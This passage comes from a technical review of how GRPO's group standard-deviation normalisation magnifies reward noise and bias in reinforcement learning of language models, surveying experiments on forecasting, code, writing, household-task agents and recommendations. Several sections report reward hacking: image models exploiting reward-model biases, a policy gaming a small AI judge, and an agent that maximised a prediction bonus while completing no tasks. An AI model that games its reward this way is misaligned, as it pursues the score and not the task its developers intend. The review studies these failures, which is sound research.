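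Wang, Gui and colleagues also measured gradients in training. They sorted prompts into six equal-sized sets by reward variance and found that the part of the gradient that comes from rewards was larger for prompts with higher variance. This suggests that groups do not count exactly equally in practice. But the paper is inconsistent about gradients at the lowest variances, describing them as substantial in a figure caption and nearly vanishing in the main text.

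### Why the harm comes from mixing prompts

Dividing by σ changes the balance between signal and noise only when groups with different standard deviations contribute to the same update. When training uses a single group, the division multiplies every advantage by the same number. The advantages keep their signs and order, the SNR is unchanged, and a different learning rate could undo the scaling. The same is true when every group in a batch has the same σ.

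Suppose half the groups in a batch resemble the near-tie group and half resemble the spread group, with τ = 0.05 throughout. The batch's total squared advantage then splits up as follows:

| Part of the total | After group normalisation | Mean-only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, near-tie groups | 2% | 0.2% |
| Noise, near-tie groups | 48% | 4.5% |
| Quality, spread groups | 48% | 91% |
| Noise, spread groups | 2% | 4.5% |
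| **All noise** | **50%** | **9%** |

With mean-only advantages, the near-tie groups make up about 5% of the total. Normalisation raises this to 50%, and nearly all of the increase is noise. Accounting for the noise that the mean absorbs in groups of four changes the totals in the last row to 49% and 7%.

The noise share also depends on how many groups are near-ties. If they make up four fifths of the batch, noise accounts for 77% of the total after normalisation and 20% with mean-only advantages. If they make up one fifth, the figures are 23% and 6%.

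Li and colleagues compare group normalisation with batch-level scaling, which divides every group's mean-only advantages by one standard deviation computed over many prompts. A common divisor leaves the shares in the mean-only column unchanged, so each group's total squared advantage is proportional to the variance of its scores. Under group normalisation, the total is the same for every group that is not exactly tied. When the differences between scores are about as large as the noise, the signs of the advantages are largely random. Batch-level scaling makes those advantages small, but group normalisation makes them as large overall as in any other untied group. Even so, group normalisation gave better results than batch-level scaling in their training runs with a two-billion-parameter model.

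The benefit of mean-only advantages in this example depends on the noise being the same for both kinds of group. Mean-only advantages give more weight to any group whose scores are far apart, even if noise caused the gap. Suppose the scorer is less reliable on the near-tie prompts, with τ = 0.2 there and 0.05 on the others. Noise then makes up 46% of the total with mean-only advantages and 52% after normalisation, so dropping the division helps little. Noise does vary between prompts, as it did with the number of travellers in the travel-plan experiment.

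### Exact ties, tiny steps and groups of two

In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cases. In "zero-variance collapse", all scores tie and the group has no effect. In "low-variance amplification", dividing by a small but non-zero σ inflates minor differences. They train models to follow instructions with up to six constraints, such as a required ending or a forbidden word. A program checks each response, and the score is the share of constraints satisfied.

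The program always gives the same response the same score, so amplification here does not require scoring noise. A response that satisfies one more constraint than each of the others in its group gets the same advantage as if it had satisfied all six and the others none.

Suppose one of eight responses scores δ higher than the other seven, which tie. Its score is 7δ/8 above the mean, and each of the others is δ/8 below it. The sample standard deviation is δ/√8, so δ cancels in the division, leaving +2.47 for the leading response and −0.35 for the others. The film-recommendation example, where the lead was one vote out of 40, gave the same values, and Li and colleagues prove that they hold for a lead of any size. Compared with a group that has 0/1 rewards and the smallest nonzero spread, the division magnifies the lead by a factor of 1/δ, or 40 in the film example.

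The leading response also gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives this maximum as (n − 1)/√n for n scores normalised by their sample standard deviation. It is 1.5 for four scores, 2.47 for eight and 7.9 for 64. If noise lifts one response slightly above an otherwise tied group, that response's advantage therefore increases with group size.

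The constant ε matters only when σ is about as small as ε. In the near-tie group of the constructed example, setting ε = 10⁻⁴ lowers the advantages by only 0.4%. The judges' noise in the travel-plan experiment was about a thousand times larger than this ε, so noise of that size would nearly always produce full-sized advantages.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that with two responses per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. Each score is half the gap away from the mean, and the population standard deviation is also half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.9. With a true gap of 0.01 and τ = 0.05, the worse response gets the +1 in 44% of scorings. Larger groups retain some information about relative gaps. Scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.90 give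 different advantages from 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, but the same advantages as 0, 0.1 and 1.

### Right-or-wrong rewards, and what small extra terms do to them

With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the spread changes relative weight by a factor of at most 1.51 among groups of eight responses that contain both rewards. Li and colleagues give the general limit for an even group size G as G/(2√(G − 1)). This limit rises to 2.1 for 16 responses and 4.0 for the 64 that DeepSeekMath used, but it does not depend on how finely a scorer divides its scale.

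Leaving out the division in Bay and Yearick's update formula replaces the factor σ with σ². A seven-to-one split in a group of eight then gets 44% of the weight of an even split, instead of 66%.

Checking programs also make mistakes, and one wrong verdict can turn a unanimous group into a mixed one. If a program accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.47. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread would still give it a large advantage, +0.875, because the error is as large as the scale allows. Extreme magnification of tiny score differences happens only with graded scores.

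Developers often add small graded terms to a right-or-wrong reward, for instance to discourage long answers. When every response in a group is wrong, the extra term turns what would have been an exact tie into a near-tie.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, works through such a case. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 that increases with length. In a group of wrong answers with scores from −0.30 to −0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.09. Dividing by it gives the highest- and lowest-scoring responses advantages of about ±1.4. Subtracting only the mean would give them advantages of about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a group with both right and wrong answers. Yu calls the normalised values "phantom advantages". They reflect real differences in length rather than scoring noise, but contain no information about which answer is correct.

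A smaller penalty does not solve the problem. Wang proves this for agents that receive a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. If every attempt in a group fails, attempt i scores a constant plus λs_i, where s_i is its prediction reward and λ is the weight on that reward. Dividing by the spread cancels λ. Reducing λ therefore has no effect as long as λs_i varies much more within the group than any other reward term and its spread is far above ε, which defaults to 10⁻⁶ in Wang's software.

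Wang tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend over the tenfold range. Values this large are impossible in a group of four scores. They occurred because the software pooled the scores of every step in four attempts, up to 200 values, which raises the maximum possible advantage to about 14.

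## Whether the errors cancel out over many updates

One objection is that random errors should cancel out as training adds up thousands of groups, because a judge that scores one response too high will score a similar one too low another time. If they do, the division makes single updates noisier but does not change what the model finally learns.

The errors cancel out over many updates only if they average zero both before and after the division, and if training includes enough independent comparisons for the averages to settle.

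### How many comparisons it takes

In a group of two, the division gives the higher-scoring response +1 and the other −1. If the true gap is d and the noise is Gaussian, the better response has an expected advantage of

2Φ(d/(τ√2)) − 1

When the true gap d between two responses is small relative to τ, the standard deviation of the noise in each score, the better response's expected advantage is about d/(τ√π). With d = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, it is 0.11. Each advantage is still +1 or −1, so the variance stays near 1, and the average over n comparisons has a standard error of about 1/√n. The expected advantage equals one standard error when n is about π(τ/d)², or 79 comparisons. At that point, the worse response still has the higher average advantage about 16% of the time. Lowering that to 2% takes over 300 comparisons. For a gap of 0.05, three comparisons are enough for the expected advantage to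 reach one standard error.

Noise causes most of this slowness. With mean-only advantages, the same gap takes 2(τ/d)², or 50 comparisons. The division raises the number to 79 because it keeps only the sign of each difference. Larger groups keep more information about the size of the differences, but averaging remains slow. By the bound Wang and colleagues derive in *RAGEN-2*, halving the typical error takes four times as many responses.

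Whether 79 comparisons is a lot depends on what causes the gap. If one response is better because it explains its steps more clearly, similar differences will appear under many other prompts, and a single large batch may contain enough of them. If the difference matters only for one prompt, the comparisons have to come from that prompt, and many training runs use each prompt only a few times.

A lower learning rate also helps, because more updates then contribute to each change in the model. But it slows learning from every group, including those with reliable scores. Group normalisation worsens this trade-off when a batch mixes near-ties with clear differences, because it raises the share of noise in the batch.

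Errors that cancel in the gradients may still affect the model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* gives two reasons. An early error changes the model, which then produces different responses for later updates. The optimizer also rescales gradients according to their history, so two opposite gradients may not produce opposite changes in the parameters.

### When the errors no longer average zero

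GRPO computes the divisor from the same noisy scores that it divides, so an error in a score changes both. As a result, the expected normalised advantage generally does not equal the expected distance from the mean divided by a constant.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) proves a related result. It treats each score as a prompt's true average plus a Gaussian deviation, and shows that for any finite group size, the expected normalised advantage differs from that deviation. The difference would be harmless if rescaling by one constant could correct it, but in groups of two no constant can. A response whose score is one standard deviation above the prompt's average has an expected advantage of 0.68. At two standard deviations it is 0.95, and at three it is 0.997. If only the mean were subtracted, the expected advantage would grow in proportion to the deviation.

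With Gaussian noise of equal size, the better of two responses still has the higher expected advantage. Skewed noise can reverse this. Suppose response A has a true quality of 0.50 and always receives that score. Response B has a true quality of 0.52, but the judge gives it 0.48 in four scorings out of five and 0.68 in the fifth. B's average score is 0.52, so the judge's errors average zero. In groups of two, B scores below A 80% of the time, so its expected advantage after dividing by the standard deviation is −0.6. If only the mean is subtracted, its expected advantage is +0.01. Over many updates, dividing by the standard deviation therefore trains the model to prefer A, while subtracting only the mean trains it to prefer B.

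This can also happen in larger groups. In a group of eight with one B and seven As, B's advantage, calculated with the population standard deviation, is +2.65 when B scores 0.68 and −2.65 when it scores 0.48, for an average of −1.59. The problem shrinks when a large group contains many responses of both kinds, because the standard deviation varies less from one scoring to the next. Errors are likely to be skewed near the ends of a scale, where a score can move further in one direction than the other.

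A reward that depends on success has the same structure. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, train models to say whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" always gets a reward b, since no test can confirm it. The answer "buggy" gets r if it comes with an input on which the program fails, which the model finds with probability p. For a buggy program, mean-only advantages favour the honest answer, "buggy", when pr is greater than b. In groups of two, advantages divided by the standard deviation favour it only when p is above one half, however large r is. With p = 0.4, r = 1 and b = 0.2, the honest answer gets twice as much reward on average but scores lower in 60% of comparisons. Bottman and Oblomkov use mean-only advantages in their experiments and note that dividing by the standard deviation moves the threshold.

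Gao and colleagues measured a shift of this kind in a trained model. They gave a bonus for diverse answers, so that training should settle on a mixture of two answers. In groups of four, their theory predicts that one answer will have a share of 0.875 with mean-only advantages and 0.686 with the division. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695. In groups of eight, the predictions are 0.792 and 0.713, and the model reached 0.717. At another group size, the two predictions are almost identical (0.813 and 0.814), so the shift does not change steadily with group size. The randomness here comes from which answers the model samples, not from a judge's errors.

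### Forecasts that became overconfident

Forecasting gives the clearest evidence that the division can change what a model learns from random rewards. A forecast of 70% may be exactly right, but it scores well only when the event happens. Developers therefore use a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. One example is based on the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for everything else). A lower Brier score is better, so the reward is its negative.

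In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was another proper score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident. Models trained with PPO or RLOO, a method that compares each response with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation, were well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to group normalisation.

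A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and three responses forecast 65%, 70% and 75%. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the advantages are:

| Forecast | Mean-only, event happens | Mean-only, it does not | Mean-only, average | Normalised, event happens | Normalised, it does not | Normalised, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.062 | +0.138 | −0.002 | −1.26 | +1.21 | −0.52 |
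| 70% | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| 75% | +0.058 | −0.142 | −0.002 | +1.19 | −1.24 | +0.46 |

The event happens 70% of the time, so the averages weight the two outcomes by 70% and 30%. With mean-only advantages, the correct forecast does best. A forecast of 75% gains a little when the event happens and loses more when it doesn't, and the weighted gain and loss balance out. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss almost equal in size. Since the event happens more often than not, the forecast of 75% then gets the higher average advantage.

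Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. They confirm that subtracting the group's mean leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. For the division, they consider the limit of very large groups. When outcome k occurs, the group's standard deviation approaches a value σ_k that depends on how widely the forecasts' scores differ under that outcome. The expected update then aims at altered probabilities, proportional to

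q_k / (σ_k + ε)

where q_k is the true probability of outcome k given the evidence. The target is correct only if σ_k is the same for every outcome. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.049 if the event happens and 0.114 if it does not, which moves the target from 70% to 84%. If the forecasts moved up to about 84%, the target would move again, to about 93%.

The proof applies to one update at a time, because the target changes as the model changes. It also assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but in training the model searches separately for each response. Depending on the values of σ_k, the division can make forecasts overconfident, make them less certain, or shift probability between outcomes.

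Ye and colleagues tested the prediction by training GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They ran one pair of experiments with the Brier score as the reward and another with the logarithmic score. Within each pair, only the division differed. On 3,188 test forecasts covering 230 later events, the results were:

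| Reward in training | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division appears to have made its probabilities worse. Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score and account for roughly half of the Brier gap in the first pair. But the models trained without the division still had significantly better scores in both pairs when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs.

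How often the model gave the correct outcome the highest probability did not differ significantly (p = 0.099 and 0.114). The damage was mostly in calibration, as the models trained with the division reported probabilities that were too extreme. The confidence intervals cover variation between test events but not between repeated training runs.

These experiments show that zero-mean noise does not always cancel out, but they do not measure the effect of a noisy judge. In forecasting, one outcome determines the scores of all the forecasts in a group, so even a very large group does not average out the randomness of that outcome. A judge's errors may be largely independent between responses. If so, the standard deviation of a large group is nearly constant from one scoring to the next, and dividing by it hardly changes the direction of the expected update. A judge would cause a problem more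 like the forecasting one if a shared error, such as a misreading of the prompt, changed the spread of the scores.

### Consistent preferences add up

Scoring bias does not average to zero, so more training cannot remove it. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge adds 0.01 to the score of the longer one. With τ = 0.05 and groups of two, the longer response has an expected advantage of 0.11, the same as if it were better by 0.01. Over many comparisons, the bias therefore stands out from the random error just as a true difference would. After 79 comparisons, the bias's total effect is about as large as the typical random error in the total. After 10,000, it is about 11 times as large.

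Errors can therefore be less likely to cancel out when the scorer has little noise. If a reward model always gives the same image the same score, a bonus of 0.001 decides every comparison between otherwise equal images. In groups of two, subtracting the mean alone would give the favoured image an advantage of 0.0005, compared with 0.25 for an image that leads by 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation raises both advantages to +1, so a bias too small to matter in a clear comparison can control the updates from near-ties.

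The reward hacking that Wang and colleagues document in *Pref-GRPO* fits this explanation. Training with the reward model HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and training with another, UnifiedReward, produced unnaturally dark ones.

They attribute both failures to the division, but the comparison with their own method does not show that the division is the cause. That method takes its win rates from a different model, and it still divides by the group's standard deviation. An improvement could therefore come from the new scorer's different biases, the use of comparisons, or the wider spread of the win rates. Testing the division would require training twice with the same reward model, once with the division and once without, while keeping the overall size of the updates similar.

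Removing the division might not have prevented these failures. If UnifiedReward's scores were about equally close together for every prompt, the division acted mainly like a higher learning rate, and mean-only training would still have favoured dark images, though perhaps more slowly. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that shrinking or clipping the normalised advantages makes the updates smaller but does not stop the model from following a biased score.

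### Why models learned from faulty code tests

Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards support part of the cancellation argument. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained language models to write short Python programs, rewarding each program by the share of three unit tests it passed. The researchers sampled 16 programs per problem and divided by the group's standard deviation. During training, they corrupted the test results at a chosen rate, drawing new errors each time a problem came up. They evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems with the correct tests.

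In the main experiment, each error reversed every test result in a group. The table gives the average reward of Qwen3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, over two evaluations late in training:

| Groups reversed | Training runs | Reward with correct tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 |

At error rates up to 20%, the measured loss was less than one percentage point, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In a small test on scientific questions, with one run per setting, reversing 30% of groups also made little difference (0.603, compared with 0.600 without errors).

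An error that reverses every result in a group is unusually easy to average out. It changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantages are exactly 1 − 2p times the correct ones. At p = 0.2, they keep their sign and 60% of their size.

A noisy judge more often makes separate errors on separate responses. The researchers tested this too, by changing which results they reversed together. At an error rate of 10%, the highest rewards during training were:

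| What each error reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct tests) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every response | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors on individual responses lowered performance by three to five points, more than errors shared by the whole group did. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

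Ties may explain part of the pattern. Suppose all 16 programs in a group pass all three tests. An error shared by the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the group still has no effect on the model. But if each of the 48 test results has an independent 10% chance of flipping, at least one will flip in 99% of such groups. The division then turns the group into a full-sized update made entirely of noise. Groups in which every program passes become more common as the model improves. But the experiments did not include training without the division, so they cannot show how much of the loss it caused.

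Two further runs replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's reward on the correct tests peaked at 0.871. With a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, even as the judge's own scores rose. This resembles the reward hacking in *Pref-GRPO* more than random error. But each judge was used in only one training run, and the researchers do not claim that they have identified the cause or that training tolerates persistent biases.

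These test rewards also limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can favour one group over another, whereas a judge's scores on a fine scale do not. With three tests, two unequal rewards differ by at least a third, unless a program is missing altogether. In a group of 16, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is therefore 0.083 and the largest is 0.516, a ratio of about six.

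## Training with and without the division

The most direct way to measure the division's effect is to train the same model twice, changing only that step. Ye and colleagues did this for forecasting, where the randomness came from events rather than a scorer. Four other studies made similar comparisons for open-ended writing, instruction following, agent tasks and recommendations. Most of their results with finely graded scores favour leaving the division out, but they do not show that scoring noise is the reason.

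Removing the division changes how much each group counts relative to the others, which is how magnified noise would do harm. It also changes the average size of the advantages. The optimizer cancels most of a change in overall size, but the change still alters the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. If that penalty is on, a fair comparison needs advantages of about the same average size in both runs.

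### Open-ended writing with a reward model

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies each response's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the rest of its group. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight responses per prompt. The quality scores came from the reward model Athene-RM-8B.

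The DARLING paper tested three rewards, each with and without the division. The first used quality alone. The second multiplied quality by the share of word sequences unique to a response. The third, DARLING's own reward, multiplied quality by a classifier's measure of differences in meaning.

On two benchmarks, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt.

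| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Arena-Hard creative writing (interval) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.74 | 61.1 (57.6–65.6) | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.57 | 68.1 (64.6–70.8) | 2.28 |
| Quality × unique word sequences | Yes | 48.48 | 65.3 (62.0–68.9) | 2.79 |
| Quality × unique word sequences | No | 53.82 | 71.9 (68.6–75.5) | 3.59 |
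| Quality × differences in meaning | Yes | 51.64 | 69.7 (66.4–73.7) | 3.35 |
| Quality × differences in meaning | No | 55.15 | 68.8 (65.5–71.7) | 5.49 |

When the researchers removed the division, the only score that fell was DARLING's on Arena-Hard, from 69.7 to 68.8, a change well inside the intervals. With quality alone as the reward, the Arena-Hard score rose by 7.0 points. The intervals for the two scores overlap slightly, but if they are the usual 95% intervals, the gain is more than twice its standard error. The intervals do not cover variation between training runs, and the researchers trained only one model per setting.

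This comparison leaves out Arena-Hard's difficult maths and coding prompts. On those, the quality-only model trained with the division scored 33.9, and the two diversity models trained without it scored 31.3 and 31.1. The diversity rewards may explain the gap, but dropping the division may not help on every kind of prompt.

The researchers attribute the gains to less amplified noise, but they assume that noise in their model of the scores rather than measuring it. Removing the division also shifts weight towards prompts with widely spread scores, which could help even with a perfectly consistent reward model if training on those prompts is more useful.

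The penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.001, is another possible cause, because the researchers did not rescale the mean-only advantages to match the normalised ones. If the scores in a typical group had a standard deviation of 3, for example, removing the division would triple the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

With 0/1 rewards for mathematics, the division made almost no difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 questions, again with eight responses each, and tested it on four sets of competition problems. Average accuracy was 23.40% with the division and 23.50% without it. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts was 53.42% with the division and 53.37% without it.

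They attribute this result to the absence of noise in the rewards. But Li and colleagues derive a limit of 1.51 on relative weights for 0/1 rewards in groups of eight, so the division should have little effect there even when the rewards are noisy. The maths runs also used a different model from the writing runs and no penalty, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of noise.

### A fixed factor in place of the division

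Weng and colleagues tried to keep the advantages at a similar size. They compared the standard formula with

A_i = 6 × (r_i − mean)

in training runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt. Each score ran from 0 to 1 and combined an AI judge's marks on a checklist, the judge's overall rating and, where possible, checks by a program. The judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B.

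Weng and colleagues plot smoothed curves of the training reward and the reward on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The two versions behaved similarly at first, but the version without the division later improved faster and reached a higher peak on both measures. They call the experiment diagnostic, and it used a weaker judge than their main runs. They give no final scores or confidence intervals for it.

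Multiplying each score's difference from its group mean by 6 is the same as dividing it by 0.167, so the result matches the normalised advantages only in a group whose standard deviation is 0.167. Normalisation gives the highest and lowest scores advantages of ±1.22 both for the scores 0, 0.5 and 1 and for the scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Multiplying by 6 gives ±3.0 for the first group and ±0.3 for the second. Across a whole batch, the total squared advantages match only if the groups' variances average 0.167².

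Weng and colleagues say that the factor keeps the advantages comparable in size, but they give no measured group spread to support this. They also note that responses to the same prompt become more alike in overall quality during training, so a factor that fits at the start could stop fitting later. If the typical standard deviation fell to 0.08, the mean-only advantages would be about half the size of the normalised ones.

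This mismatch probably had little effect, since the optimizer largely cancels changes in overall gradient size and the penalty coefficient was only 0.001. The delay before the curves separated also fits the idea that near-ties cause the harm, because near-ties should become more common as responses converge. But the curves don't show whether the harm came from magnified noise or from the extra weight that the division gives to small, real differences. Batch-level scaling would have been a cleaner comparison, because its divisor adjusts to the current spread of scores.

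### A small bonus that took over training

In Wang's experiments, the division determined whether an agent could still do its task at all. Wang trained Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent made four attempts at each task, each up to 50 steps long, and earned 10 for a success and 0 for a failure.

At every step, the agent also predicted simple features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and scored it from 0 to 1. The bonus for a step was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 earned 0.03. Over a whole attempt, the rises and falls mostly cancelled, so the bonuses added up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

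In groups where all four attempts at a task fail, the division magnifies both this bonus and a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions. Wang measured advantages of ±5 to ±9 in these groups, compared with about ±0.1 without the division.

Wang's explanation therefore depends on the prediction bonus, the division and the all-fail groups. To test it, Wang removed one at a time. The table shows success rates from the last six checks during training, each with 32 episodes, and from a larger test on 140 tasks afterwards.

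| Prediction bonus | Division | All-fail groups | Late in training | 140-task test (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 1.0% | 0.7% (0.1–3.9) |
| No | Yes | Kept | 49.5% | 42.9% (35.0–51.2) |
| Yes | No | Kept | 51.6% | 52.9% (44.7–61.0) |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% (32.9–49.0) |
| No | No | Kept | 52.6% | 57.9% (49.6–65.8) |

With all three ingredients present, the success rate first reached zero at step 85 of 150. Removing any one of them prevented the collapse.

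Wang describes a feedback loop in which training rewards the agent for making its surroundings predictable when every attempt in a group fails. The agent drifts towards familiar situations and completes fewer tasks, which produces more all-fail groups. By the end of training, the agent predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Wang calls this state a "dark room", after a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises does not stay in a dark room.

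The amplified signal in this case was small but systematic. The program checked each prediction against what happened, and the agent could earn the bonus by changing its behaviour. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the division can turn a minor part of the reward into the main target of training, but weaker evidence about scoring noise, which the model cannot learn to produce.

The collapse recurred with a second random seed, with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and in groups of 8 and 16. It also happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the final score is a fraction between 0 and 1. In the smaller version of WebShop, the success rate was 60.4% without the bonus, 1.0% with the bonus and the division, and 59.4% with the bonus and mean-only advantages.

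Wang switched off the division 70 steps after one agent had collapsed to zero successes. The advantages shrank to about 0.1, but the agent still had no successes in any of the 11 later checks. By then, there were no successful attempts left to learn from.

It is less clear whether the healthy runs differ from each other. Dropping the all-fail groups left the success rate about ten points below the baseline late in training. Wang attributes this partly to lost data, since the filter removed between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. But on the 140 tasks, the filtered run was only two points behind the baseline from the same seed.

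In the runs without the bonus, removing the division raised success by 15 points on the 140 tasks, but by only 3 points late in training and 2 points on a separate set of unseen tasks (from 42.1% to 44.3%). Wang trained only one model with neither the bonus nor the division, so this gain may not be reliable.

Tests of other training methods suggest that the collapse depends on dividing by the spread within a group. GiGPO, a variant that groups individual steps and keeps the within-group division, also collapsed. REINFORCE++, which uses batch-level scaling, reached 48.4% with the bonus and 55.2% without it. RLOO, which does not divide by a standard deviation, reached 40.6% with the bonus and 44.8% without it. Each result comes from a single run that Wang evaluated only during training.

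### A random bonus of the same size

Another run in Wang's study came closer to testing the effect of scoring noise. It kept the division but replaced the prediction bonus with random values that had the same variance at each step and that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, 26 points below the baseline, but the agent did not collapse.

The account in the previous sections would predict this result. Random values give the agent no consistent target, so they cannot lead it into a dark room. But they turn all-fail groups, which would otherwise contain little or no information, into large updates in random directions. The drop is far larger than the uncertainty of the late-training average, which Wang estimates at about 3.4 points.

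The main results do not include a matching run with random values and mean-only advantages, which would show how much of the loss came from the division. The loss in that run would probably be small, since the real prediction bonus, which was the same size, did little harm once Wang removed the division. However, this is an inference from a different kind of signal, and the random-bonus result comes from only one run.

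### Fractions of a vote

The recommendation experiments of Li and colleagues give mixed results. One run that divided by the group's standard deviation broke down. It trained Llama-3.2-3B with the fractional reward described earlier, in which a title's score is the share of respondents who named it. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference copy, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. In five of their runs with 0/1 rewards, it was between 0.26 and 0.47 after 2,000 steps.

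The same combination of reward and division did not break down in later runs with Qwen3.5-2B. Those runs also controlled the length of the lists, with small rewards for the right length and a cap on tokens. The model performed as well as with a 0/1 reward that counted a title as correct if anyone had named it. Recall is the share of people's suggestions that appear in the model's list of 20. The difference in recall was −0.08 points over three seeds, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to +0.29.

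The model and the length control had both changed, so the comparison does not show which change prevented the breakdown. It does support the researchers' description of their analysis as a worst case, since a model can train normally with fractional rewards and the division.

A second experiment varied the noise itself. Its source was known, because the usual method scores a list against one randomly chosen respondent. At the start of training, that random choice accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Li and colleagues reduced it by averaging the reward over two, four or all respondents. They compared the division with a fixed divisor that was the same for every group. The table gives the recall on validation data:

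| Respondents averaged | Fixed divisor (two seeds) | Group standard deviation (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.52 | 24.00 |
| 2 | 24.00 | 24.26 |
| 4 | 24.67 | 24.65 |
| All | 24.86 | 23.68 |

With the fixed divisor, recall rose steadily as the noise fell. With group normalisation, recall rose until the average covered four people, then dropped below its starting point. The division therefore did best when this noise was greatest and worst when there was none.

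This result suggests that the harm depends on the reward's scale as well as its noise, since averaging also makes the scale finer. Li and colleagues think the division magnified the smaller steps, especially because this experiment sampled requests in proportion to their number of respondents, so requests with the finest scales appeared most often. When they sampled every request equally, the fractional reward did slightly better with group normalisation than with batch-level scaling (22.53 and 21.95 on the test set).

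The drop in recall was concentrated in requests with only one respondent, where averaging makes no difference to the score. Averaging over all respondents still lowered recall on these requests by 4.2 points, so the loss must have come from updates on other requests. This supports the argument that magnifying score differences under one prompt can damage responses to another.

Averaging over everyone who replied also leaves some randomness, because other people might have replied instead. If one person in 40 names a title, its score is 0.025, and the standard error of that share is also about 0.025. A one-vote lead is therefore weak evidence of what the wider public would recommend. The recorded votes stay the same each time the request appears, so this error does not average out over repeated updates, whereas a judge's errors might, because they are fresh each time.

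The choice between group and batch-level scaling mattered less for the 0/1 reward that accepted any respondent's suggestion. Group normalisation led by 0.69 points with the two-billion-parameter model, but the difference was close to zero with four and nine billion parameters. On book recommendations, batch-level scaling led by 0.43 points, but the interval included zero.

### Warning signs during training

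Developers usually cannot see a response's true quality, but they can watch for several signs that the division is magnifying reward differences that don't reflect it. Each of these signs can also have other causes.

The training score may keep rising while an outside measure stalls or falls, as happened with the image models in *Pref-GRPO* and when a small AI judge replaced unit tests in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. As in those cases, a widening gap between the two measures suggests scoring bias more than noise, and bias can widen the gap even without the division.

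Large advantages in groups with little spread are a more direct sign. Group normalisation gives every untied group full-sized advantages, so developers only need to count the groups whose standard deviation is small compared with the scoring noise, τ. At an SNR of 1, the scores have an expected variance of 2τ², or a standard deviation of about 1.4τ. Groups well below this level probably contain more noise than real differences, although the estimate is rough for small groups.

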